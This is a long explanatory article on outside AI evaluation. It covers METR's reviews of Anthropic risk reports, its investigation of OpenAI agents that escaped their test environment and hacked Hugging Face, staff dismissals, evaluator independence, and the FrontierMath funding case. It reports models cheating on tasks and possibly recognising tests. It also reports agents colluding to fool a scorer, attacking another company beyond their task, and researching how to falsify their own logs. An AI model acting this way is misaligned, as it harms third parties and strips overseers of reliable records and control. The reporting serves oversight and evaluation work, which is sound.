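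METR's other objection was that the model might have recognised Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour as tests. METR also knew of misbehaviour that those tests had missed. While measuring time horizons, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, though it had looked for cheating differently each time. METR rated itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the assessment.

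METR (2026) nevertheless agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident in this conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

Private information reduced some of METR's concerns and increased others. For instance, Anthropic told METR that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true score was probably lower than the published one. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability the experiment tested, but slightly more inclined to suspect undiscovered problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

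### What the May review found

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* covered four kinds of catastrophic risk. METR reviewed one section, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. The survey was again the main evidence.

The survey asked whether modest improvements to the tools around Opus 4.6 could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, three of the 16 participants said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five again, and reported in February that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. However, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that one of the five never answered the question directly, and that Anthropic had counted this missing response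 as a negative one.

In March, METR wrote that all five had changed their answers, not noticing that one response was missing. It learned this from Anthropic while working on the May review. A reader could have found the five original answers by comparing the February report with the system card, but could not have learned that one of them had no replacement.

METR rated the miscount a significant issue, although 15 negative answers out of 16 would have supported nearly the same argument. It had other objections to the survey as well:

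- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If every participant had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could have reported exactly the same result.
- Anthropic went back only to people whose answers implied a higher risk. If any of the other 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out.
- The survey told participants that Anthropic would use it to help rule a threshold in or out, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".
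- METR's earlier experiments had made it doubt that people can judge accurately how AI affects their own work.

The argument also had gaps that no survey could fill. Anthropic took the model's inability to fully automate AI research as sufficient evidence that the risk was low. METR replied that an AI that wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results could speed up progress enormously, even if people still chose the direction. Anthropic also used AI research as an early indicator for other fields, such as weapons development. METR thought this was probably right but wanted to see an argument for it.

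METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion. It agreed because of its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and because the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated research in any of the relevant fields.

The case Anthropic made privately to METR was somewhat better than its public one. It included analyses of how staff used the model, results from Anthropic's capability index, and examples of the model's mistakes. METR considered these meaningful evidence of lower risk, but still needed evidence from outside the company to call the risk very low.

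### Why there are two versions

METR published both of its 2026 reviews in two versions. In the original, METR assessed the report as Anthropic first sent or published it. In the updated version, METR took account of revisions that Anthropic had made or planned after seeing METR's criticisms.

In March, Anthropic's revisions led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones. In May, METR dropped one significant issue and one minor one because it expected Anthropic to revise the report in two ways. Anthropic would make clear that a respondent had never answered the question directly, and it would add the word "modest" to its description of the improved tools, since leaving it out had made the survey result sound slightly stronger than it was. METR said it would publish another review if the revised report differed in any important way from what it expected. Neither change addressed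 the central problem, and METR found the evidence inadequate in both versions of the May review.

METR advises people to read the original reviews, which is good advice for anyone trying to judge Anthropic as well as its reports. The October 2025 review assessed an argument that METR had already helped to repair, and a footnote gave the number of earlier issues. The original 2026 reviews show how good Anthropic's reasoning was before an outsider improved it, so they are a better guide to the quality of the reports and sections that nobody outside the company reviews.

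### A true conclusion with a weak argument

METR rejected the argument but accepted the result, and a reader might remember only the acceptance. The two judgments should affect trust differently, as a rough calculation with invented numbers can show.

Suppose a reader is 70% confident that the risk from Opus 4.6 is very low. A survey with such a broad lowest answer might come out negative 95% of the time if the risk is very low, and 80% of the time if it isn't. A negative result would then raise the reader's confidence only to 73%. Suppose also that months of public use would pass without credible reports of automated research 95% of the time if the risk is very low, and 20% of the time if it isn't. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, the absence of such reports would raise the reader's confidence further, to 93%. Without the survey it would have reached 92%, so Anthropic's argument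 contributes very little to the reader's agreement with its conclusion.

Readers could therefore reasonably believe this claim and still put little trust in the next one if Anthropic supports it in the same way. A survey gives little warning as models improve if its results look the same whether staff think a danger is 40% likely or almost impossible. METR limited its agreement to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and explicitly excluded Claude Mythos Preview.

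The evidence that persuaded METR, months of uneventful public use, also comes too late to help a company decide whether to release a model, because the public has to bear the risk before the evidence exists. Such evidence may be weaker for automated research than for other dangers. If a model began to speed up research dramatically, the developer's staff would probably notice first, and outsiders might not hear about it for some time.

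METR's agreement also covers only what it examined, which did not include the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic later found that the report had omitted the platforms on which contractors give feedback on its models, where its bioweapon filters had been off. It raised its assessment of the risk as of February from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Even if METR had reviewed those sections, it might well have missed the omission, since a reviewer who starts from a company's argument can easily fail to notice what the company overlooked.

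### Whether criticism makes a reviewer credible

The May review is better evidence of METR's honesty than a favourable one would have been. A reviewer that only wanted to please Anthropic would have been very unlikely to disclose a counting error that favoured the company, or to write that the report failed to support its conclusion. Readers who wondered whether METR would criticise a company that gives it access now have reason to put more weight on METR's agreement elsewhere. Anthropic also deserves some credit for supplying the information that exposed the error and allowing METR to publish it.

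That credit is limited because METR has never recorded a critical issue in these reviews and accepted the main conclusion in all three. The simplest explanation is that the models were not capable enough to be very dangerous. However, a reviewer that felt free to criticize a company's reasoning but not its conclusions would have produced the same record. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a case in which the evidence pointed to substantial risk.

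Anthropic could also have stopped publication. In October 2025, METR had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check the review for confidential information and not interfere with its conclusions. For both 2026 reviews, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication while the two sides were still trying out the process. Anthropic asked for no changes in October or May. In March, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

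The same terms allowed METR to say publicly, at any point, that a review was under way, which makes a veto much harder to hide. In the earlier calculation about private failures, readers could not distinguish a suppressed failure from a pass. If METR has announced a review and nothing is published, readers at least know to ask why. METR said it wanted to remove the general veto in future and let companies check only for information that needed redacting.

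### New terms with four companies

Later in May, METR published the *Frontier Risk Report*, for which it examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This was METR's own assessment, so it did not have to start from a company's argument. METR's lawyers, Neal & Leroy (2026), describe agreements that also let METR review non-public information about the models' abilities and safeguards.

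METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies and a public one covering them all. METR's announcement, as reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, says the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report but had no editorial control over the report itself.

| METR publication | View of the company's reasoning | View of the company's conclusion | Company's power over the text |
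|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 review | Mostly clear, overconfident in places | Agreed | Check for confidential information |
| March 2026 review | Several claims weak | Agreed | Redaction and a general veto |
| May 2026 review | Inadequate to support the conclusion | Agreed | Redaction and a general veto |
| May 2026 four-company report | No company argument to review | No company conclusion to review | Approval of non-public evidence, no editorial control |

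The new terms protect METR's ability to publish its conclusions better than its ability to publish the evidence for them. A company could approve the release of reassuring facts and withhold worrying ones. METR could still state its view, but readers would see a one-sided selection of the reasons for it. The private reports may make companies more open with an evaluator, but the public cannot use the most sensitive criticism, which appears only in those reports, to decide which company to trust.

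The secureainow newsletter's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* called the pilot a good model for what Congress should require, partly because the companies had no right to approve the final report. Companies currently take part voluntarily. When Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could request an external review but had not done so.

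## OpenAI: an outside incident investigation and three dismissals

METR's reviews of Anthropic dealt with possible catastrophes, while its OpenAI investigation dealt with an actual incident. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their test environment and spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI disclosed its models' role on July 21, 2026, and METR published its outside investigation on August 26. On October 9, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been METR's technical contact for the investigation.

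The evidence on these events comes from METR's report, statements from both sides, and press coverage. The recorded reactions come mostly from people who already follow AI closely, so they are a poor guide to what the wider public thought.

### Seven questions and six days

OpenAI first said that its agents had broken in on their own to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. On July 28, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents and allow deeper investigation of the most serious ones. A day later, it had an agreement with OpenAI to investigate this one.

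METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was the work of two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. The agreement limited them to seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what the agents did, and in what order
- how they reasoned about it
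- whether they tried to hide their actions
- how they worked together
- whether the benchmark itself had encouraged the misbehaviour

The first six resemble questions METR had proposed the day before, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement left out three other questions from METR's proposal: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs.

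OpenAI originally planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises. It invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it.

| Visit | Agent transcripts available | Limit on METR's use of OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| July 29 to 31 | About 285 | 40 million tokens a minute |
| August 5 to 6 | The same 285 | 180 million tokens a minute |
| August 15 to 16 | About 1,300 | 400 million tokens a minute |

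OpenAI had selected the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, a method likely to miss agents that did something else or held back. The later set included every transcript that matched a simple search for contact with the agents' main message board. All the transcripts included the agents' raw reasoning. The investigators also received more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or query the main model involved, an unreleased one that OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers.

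The extra visits improved the findings. Until the third visit, for example, the investigators thought a recurring word in the messages referred to a project phase. It was part of the name of an agent that had given the other agents hundreds of assignments.

### What METR found

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on the benchmark, each supposedly isolated from the rest. METR found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had mistakenly been given tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and they worked together to fool the automated scorer. Some joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned work.

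METR concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. This corrects OpenAI's first account, and it matters for safety because agents trying to steal answers might stop at one benchmark, but agents that attack another company to find out how they will be judged could behave the same way in many settings. The agents also researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, though all those that METR found were small and obvious experiments.

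The investigation gave outsiders far better evidence on the questions it covered. That evidence should have lowered confidence in OpenAI's first announcement, and for some readers it did. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wrote that people learned only in August, partly from METR, that things were "much worse" than the initial announcements had implied. They are prominent critics of the whole industry and had little confidence to begin with. Cotra had followed AI risk professionally for years, but she still titled her personal account of the investigation *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and called the incident a "major warning shot".

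OpenAI's reputation for openness may have improved at the same time. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent and praised OpenAI for bringing in outsiders during its own inquiry. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had already commended OpenAI's cooperation in July, but added that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he wanted more disclosure. A reader could, without contradiction, trust OpenAI's candour more and its control over its agents less, and a survey that measured only overall trust in OpenAI would miss both changes.

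### What METR could not establish

The investigators estimated that they had records of slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board from July 7 to 13. They thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages before OpenAI copied them, but could not rule it out, because agents had gained control of some of OpenAI's systems by then. They also could not rule out that an agent had successfully edited its transcript afterwards.

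The amount of material was a more serious problem. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. One million tokens is about 750,000 words, which takes around 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Three people reading eight hours a day for six days would finish fewer than three transcripts of that length out of 1,300.

METR delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents missed data, invented differences between datasets, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case an agent had disguised a malicious change as a harmless one, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident and had produced 122 of the transcripts in the later set. METR saw no sign that it had lied in its analysis but was not confident it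 would have caught a lie. Using another company's model would have avoided this conflict of interest but would presumably have meant showing OpenAI's internal records to a competitor.

The counts of agents and messages are probably the most reliable findings, because METR could check them against the underlying data. Its explanations of why agents acted as they did depend more on the analysis agents' judgment.

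### OpenAI's influence over the text

METR had the right to describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR's private report to the company contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and METR had to paraphrase some of the others. METR also had the right to say whether any important redaction remained unexplained, and it said that none did. This gives readers some protection against the private failures described earlier.

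OpenAI commented on more than redactions, and METR changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR wrote in a footnote that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and that this had affected its decisions on drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its substantive conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but the disclosure gives readers a reason to trust the report's facts more than its tone.

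A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* was also posted, criticized OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes, and suggested requiring it by law after sufficiently serious incidents.

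The excluded subjects matter as much as the redactions. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day as METR's. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's report showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI has since started to watch its agents' reasoning and actions more closely. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. Those claims were the most important part of the story for a customer deciding whether OpenAI could now contain its agents, and in August the customer had to take OpenAI's word for them.

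On October 22, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, which were a reason for less confidence in the monitoring, at least until OpenAI had fixed them.

### The cost of a thorough inquiry

METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, which METR valued at about $400,000 over the six days. METR's October 2026 proposal for alignment assessments reportedly put the cost of a thorough two-month inquiry at more than $10 million. Sixty days at the August rate would cost about $4 million, so the estimate must also cover more intensive work or other expenses.

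METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. A $10 million inquiry would use 14% of that. An evaluator could pay for a few such inquiries from donations, but not one for every serious incident at every company.

Free credits are a partial solution. METR has little use for them beyond the investigation, so they are a weaker inducement than a fee, but they let the company under investigation decide how much analysis its investigators can do. OpenAI raised METR's usage limit tenfold. A company that wanted a shallower inquiry could refuse a similar increase without editing the report.

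### An investigator's family tie

The investigation also faced an accusation of conflict of interest because Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how the company handles risk.

METR's defence concerns timing and funding. Its report came out on August 26, two weeks before *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) announced Christiano's appointment on September 9, and OpenAI did not pay for the work. These are good answers to the suggestion that an investigator's husband was already on OpenAI's board during the investigation, or that METR had sold a favourable report. They are less complete on the period before the announcement, because people usually discuss a board seat for some time before they take it. Readers would need to know when those discussions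 began and when METR learned of them.

Little in the August report looks like a favour to OpenAI. Its main findings embarrassed the company, and two other investigators put their names to them. If the tie had any effect, it was most likely on emphasis and tone, where METR has already acknowledged other pressures. Christiano wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and he urged outsiders to judge companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

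The tie matters more for future work, because any later METR finding about OpenAI's safety oversight would also concern a committee that includes Christiano. METR could address much of this conflict by keeping Cotra out of assessments of OpenAI and saying so publicly.

Cotra herself has warned against expecting too much of outside evaluators. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she worried that people were talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science could support it, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. An investigator with no ties to OpenAI would face the same difficulty.

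### Three dismissals and two accounts

OpenAI dismissed the researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and said its work required a high degree of trust. It did not publicly specify what each of them had done.

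Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. The researchers described three different situations.

| Researcher | Role | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation | He tried to follow OpenAI's policies while the company was still developing them for an unprecedented investigation |
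| Balesni | Worked with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor | He kept his managers informed, believed senior staff supported the work, and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
| Wang | Co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe | She had authorised access to an executive's email for recruiting, asked for its removal, accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes |

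Only Korbak's case directly concerns contact with METR. He wrote on X that OpenAI had told him, without giving details, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. All three denied leaking information to the press about models that would be harder to monitor, and said OpenAI had never spoken to them about a rumour concerning a shared board memo.

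The two accounts conflict most directly over the rules. OpenAI called its policies clear, while the researchers wrote that the company was making policy for the investigation as it went along. Both could be partly right, because a general rule against sharing confidential information may be clear and still leave an employee unsure what to tell an investigator the company has invited in. An outsider would need to see the messages and the policies in force that summer to settle the matter.

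OpenAI had legitimate reasons to control what METR received. The incident involved security weaknesses and unreleased models, and on August 31 METR disclosed two security incidents of its own from earlier in the year. In one, attackers had stolen a key to public AI models, though METR believed they had reached no sensitive information. An employer may also have legal or personal reasons not to explain a dismissal in public, so OpenAI's lack of detail is only weak evidence against it. In their letter, the researchers give more detail and volunteer the awkward fact that Wang opened an executive's email, but they have an obvious interest in how readers judge them.

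### Whether staff will still talk to evaluators

The dismissals did not change the evidence in METR's August report, because the transcripts and messages are the same whichever account is true. If Korbak did tell METR more than OpenAI wanted, that probably made the report better informed.

Future evidence is more at risk. Evaluators depend on employees to explain how a dataset was made, mention a file that nobody asked for or admit that an official answer is wrong. METR spoke with nine researchers in August. If one in ten employees would admit to a false answer, as in the earlier example, evaluators who interviewed nine would miss it 39% of the time. If fear of dismissal halved that share, they would miss it 63% of the time (0.95^9). A company could therefore keep giving evaluators the same interviews and documents while the evidence grew weaker.

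Employees can become more careful without knowing which account is true, because they know that METR's contact lost his job and that he attributes this to how he communicated with METR. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals had left former colleagues unsure what was permitted, and feared that OpenAI might use the affair to end its work with METR or limit what auditors could see. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI replied to the letter with an internal memo and a public statement, but how far these reassured staff is unknown.

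The effect on outsiders' confidence depends on whose account they believe. Those who accept OpenAI's could conclude that the company protects sensitive information, which may make it easier to give evaluators deeper access. Those who believe the researchers have reason to discount future interviews with OpenAI staff, and perhaps to read a lack of complaints as a sign of fear. Outsiders who can't decide should still put somewhat less weight on what employees tell evaluators, because the chilling effect does not depend on OpenAI's motives.

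The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules, agreed before an investigation starts, could specify what staff may share and whom to ask when unsure, and could protect anyone who answers an evaluator's question in good faith. OpenAI would give up little secrecy, since it would still decide what was confidential. Evaluators could publish the rules alongside their findings so that readers knew how freely staff had been able to speak.

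OpenAI has not ended outside access. METR published its work on the monitoring system 13 days after OpenAI confirmed the dismissals, and in November the company signed its agreements with four outside assessors. But METR may have finished the monitoring work before the dismissals, and a signed agreement gives evaluators access without showing how much employees will tell them.

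## The dispute over evaluators' independence

On September 12, 2026, two and a half weeks after METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outsiders far deeper access than METR had received at OpenAI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies should slow down, partly because of the attack and partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development. As a first step, he wanted every frontier company to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and its training methods. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors.

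Amodei acknowledged that a company's own documents are not enough. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", he wrote (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

Objections came within days, many of them about METR, the only evaluator Amodei named in his pledge. Participants in the dispute have argued mostly in essays and interviews, and they offer few measurements of whether ties to a company change what an evaluator finds, or whether people trust an evaluator less once they know about those ties.

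### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei cited banking as a precedent, because regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. Those supervisors work for the government, have a legal right to see the bank's records and can order it to change its practices. METR, by contrast, is a private charity with only the rights Anthropic grants it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) says it is not and calls the comparison with banking a "malicious lie" meant to sabotage real regulation.

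The evidence doesn't support the charge of malice. Amodei used banking as a precedent for placing outsiders among employees, and he called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies, which goes beyond self-regulation. METR can also publish its conclusions, an advantage over American bank supervisors, who must keep their ratings of individual banks confidential. But Gyges is right that the comparison could mislead. A reader who knows what a bank supervisor can do may wrongly assume that METR can stop Anthropic from releasing a dangerous model.

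Anthropic can also withdraw the access. Nolan (2026) reported the pledge as permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, but a company's promise is easier to undo than a law. Gyges argues that METR's staff know they could lose their place if they "don't play nice". METR provided some evidence for this worry when it acknowledged that fear of discouraging future invitations had affected the drafting of its OpenAI report. A commenter on the forum post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* thought the fear of losing access was a much better criticism of evaluators than their friendships.

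Anthropic announced the arrangement publicly, so if it withdrew, METR's departure would be news, and customers and regulators would ask for the reason. An open break is therefore unlikely. The prospect of publicity does less to deter Anthropic from answering METR's questions more slowly or inviting it to fewer meetings, because outsiders would probably never notice.

### Friends, staff and money

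METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks this understates the problem. Accounting standards would normally disqualify an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit, and Gyges believes METR would probably have to stand aside under those standards. Gyges challenges METR to hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. METR could do this at fairly low cost, and the result would be more convincing than either side's description of METR's social ties.

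The second objection is that METR has too few people. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Even if all 35 worked only on evaluations, there would be fewer than nine for each of the four companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report*. The objection is strong if METR is supposed to watch everything Anthropic does, but weaker if METR investigates a few important questions. The three investigators at OpenAI did the latter, although they had to leave most of the reading to AI agents.

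On money, METR's defence is that it takes no funding from frontier companies. Gyges replies that it accepts free use of their models, which is the product they sell, and that this is worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces an indirect link to Anthropic through METR's donors:

- Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic.
- Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei.
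- Under an earlier name, it funded the organisation from which METR later split off.
- It also funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that recently gave METR $10 million.

Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving always meant the $10 million for METR, but admits having no proof. If the grant is part of the money METR raised in the six months to August 2026, it is about a seventh of the total. METR could survive losing a donor of that size, though the loss would be noticeable. The link also runs through several organisations, and nobody has shown that a donor tried to influence a finding. The link is a reason for METR to publish its grant terms, but it is only weak evidence that METR's reports are wrong.

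### Suspicion in Washington

Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives also consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics pointed to an Anthropic employee who had just moved to METR, and to the marriage between one of the Hugging Face investigators and a new member of OpenAI's board. Others object to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose members fund and staff much of AI safety research.

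Closeness to companies and belief in effective altruism would tend to bias an evaluator in different directions. An evaluator with friends at a company might go easy on it, while one who joined the effective altruism movement partly out of fear of AI might see danger where there is little. An evaluator could also have both biases, exaggerating the danger of AI in general while vouching for the one company whose staff share the evaluator's outlook. Critics who suspect METR of this would want to know whether it treats Anthropic more gently than OpenAI or Google on the same evidence.

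A calculation with invented numbers shows how much such suspicions should matter. In the earlier example, a reader who was 70% confident in a safety claim became 92% confident after it passed a strong test, and 13% confident after it failed. Suppose the reader now thinks the evaluator might be so friendly that it passes everything, or so alarmed that it fails everything.

| Reader's suspicion | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
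|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 13% |
| 20% chance that the evaluator passes everything | 86% | 13% |
| 50% chance that the evaluator passes everything | 79% | 13% |
| 20% chance that the evaluator fails everything | 92% | 40% |

An evaluator biased enough to pass everything would never report a failure, so suspecting METR of friendliness is no reason to discount its criticism. METR's finding in May that Anthropic's report didn't support its own conclusion should therefore count in full even with Gyges. Likewise, an official who thinks METR is alarmist should accept its agreement that the risk was very low. Real bias is usually milder than this and may affect an evaluator's choice of questions or tone, which is harder for readers to correct for.

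The main reply to both charges is that few other people can do the work. Companies and safety officials told Curi that AI research has always been a small, close-knit field and that former company employees are well suited to evaluating models. The forum commenter made the same point about American financial regulators, who often come from Wall Street and return to it because few others understand the business.

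This reply is partly right. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. Few people outside the leading companies have trained a frontier model, so an evaluator that refused to hire from them would understand less of what it saw. But Chiodo's own experience suggests there are auditors outside METR's circle, even if few of the 30 companies could have been frontier developers. A shortage of experts also doesn't explain why evaluators need to share a building with company staff. METR could move, or make new recruits wait a year or two before assessing a former employer.

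The alternatives also have problems. Booz Allen, a defence contractor that evaluates AI for its clients, has fewer obvious links to effective altruism, but as a contractor it depends on winning contracts. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models. Those reviewers would have the expertise and a strong motive to find faults, but they would also have a strong motive to steal what they saw. A White House official told Curi that the companies had the most expertise and should agree among themselves on what they wanted. That would let the companies choose their evaluators, when the original complaint was that evaluators were too close to the companies.

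### Access without evidence, and evidence without a standard

Even an evaluator with no ties to anyone could produce little of value. Brookings responded to the companies' pledges by asking how to ensure that the results of this access are useful. Chiodo told Krywko that giving auditors a million documents has the same effect as giving them none, because they can't get anything done. He said auditors mainly need access to people.

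Embedding evaluators gives them that access but makes it harder for them to stay detached. Chiodo expects embedded auditors to join the staff for drinks on Fridays and to struggle to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating evaluators, as Gujarat does with its environmental auditors, might help. But an evaluator who leaves after a year takes away much of the knowledge that made the access useful.

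The model's own behaviour may also mislead embedded evaluators. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, reported that frontier models change their behaviour depending on who they seem to be talking to, and that they tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously. The effects were small on average, and newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised somebody. An evaluator who tests a model through an employee's account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than an ordinary customer would.

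Cotra worries that people are discussing auditing before the science is ready, a problem that would remain even if an evaluator had perfect access. She argues that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Someone who "verified" such a vague claim would only be giving an opinion.

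She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk, looking for evidence in many ways, and publishing as much of it as they can. Companies could then copy each other's methods, and researchers outside the industry could join the debate over standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators. They would still have to trust METR not to lie, but they wouldn't need to trust its judgment on every difficult question. A company would also find it harder to get away with hiring a lenient evaluator.

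Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) raises the same worry, warning that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify companies' safety claims about scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer, whereas Cotra would rather produce new evidence first. The two plans are compatible if companies can make their claims more precise. For example, a company might claim that its monitoring system catches at least 95% of a defined set of attacks, which an evaluator could test. Few claims in today's risk reports are so specific.

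In an earlier statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that its work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots and that nobody should consider it an audit. This weakens Gyges's charge that METR was complicit in exaggerating its role. But few people who read that a company has given METR access will look up an old disclaimer, so METR would need to repeat it whenever a company announces a larger role for it.

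Publishing the evidence also depends on the company. Amodei's pledge lets Anthropic redact material that is proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Edwards expects redaction to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". The first test of these terms was a setback for Cotra's plan. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

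Companies can influence the field before anyone writes a report. *The AI Eval Political Economy* argues that developers gain from findings that their models are powerful, even alarmingly so, and can encourage such findings through the access they give and the results they feature in system cards. An honest evaluator could still spend most of its time on questions that suit the company.

### OpenAI's money and the FrontierMath benchmark

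The best-known case of an undisclosed tie in AI evaluation involved a mathematics benchmark, where the stakes were much lower than in safety testing. In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems written by professional mathematicians. Most were unpublished, so that models could not have learned the answers from the internet. The best models at the time solved less than 2% of the problems.

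On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems. Epoch AI updated its paper at the same time to acknowledge OpenAI's support, which it had not mentioned in November. In January 2025, after a forum user pointed out the change, Epoch AI explained that its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. It also admitted that it had not told all the contributing mathematicians who was paying. One of its leaders said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them.

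Besides the money, OpenAI's access to the benchmark was also a problem. OpenAI owned the 300 questions it had commissioned and had the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch AI held back. The companies had agreed verbally that OpenAI would not train its models on the questions. Anyone who read the result in December and assumed OpenAI had never seen the questions was mistaken, and nothing in the original paper would have corrected them.

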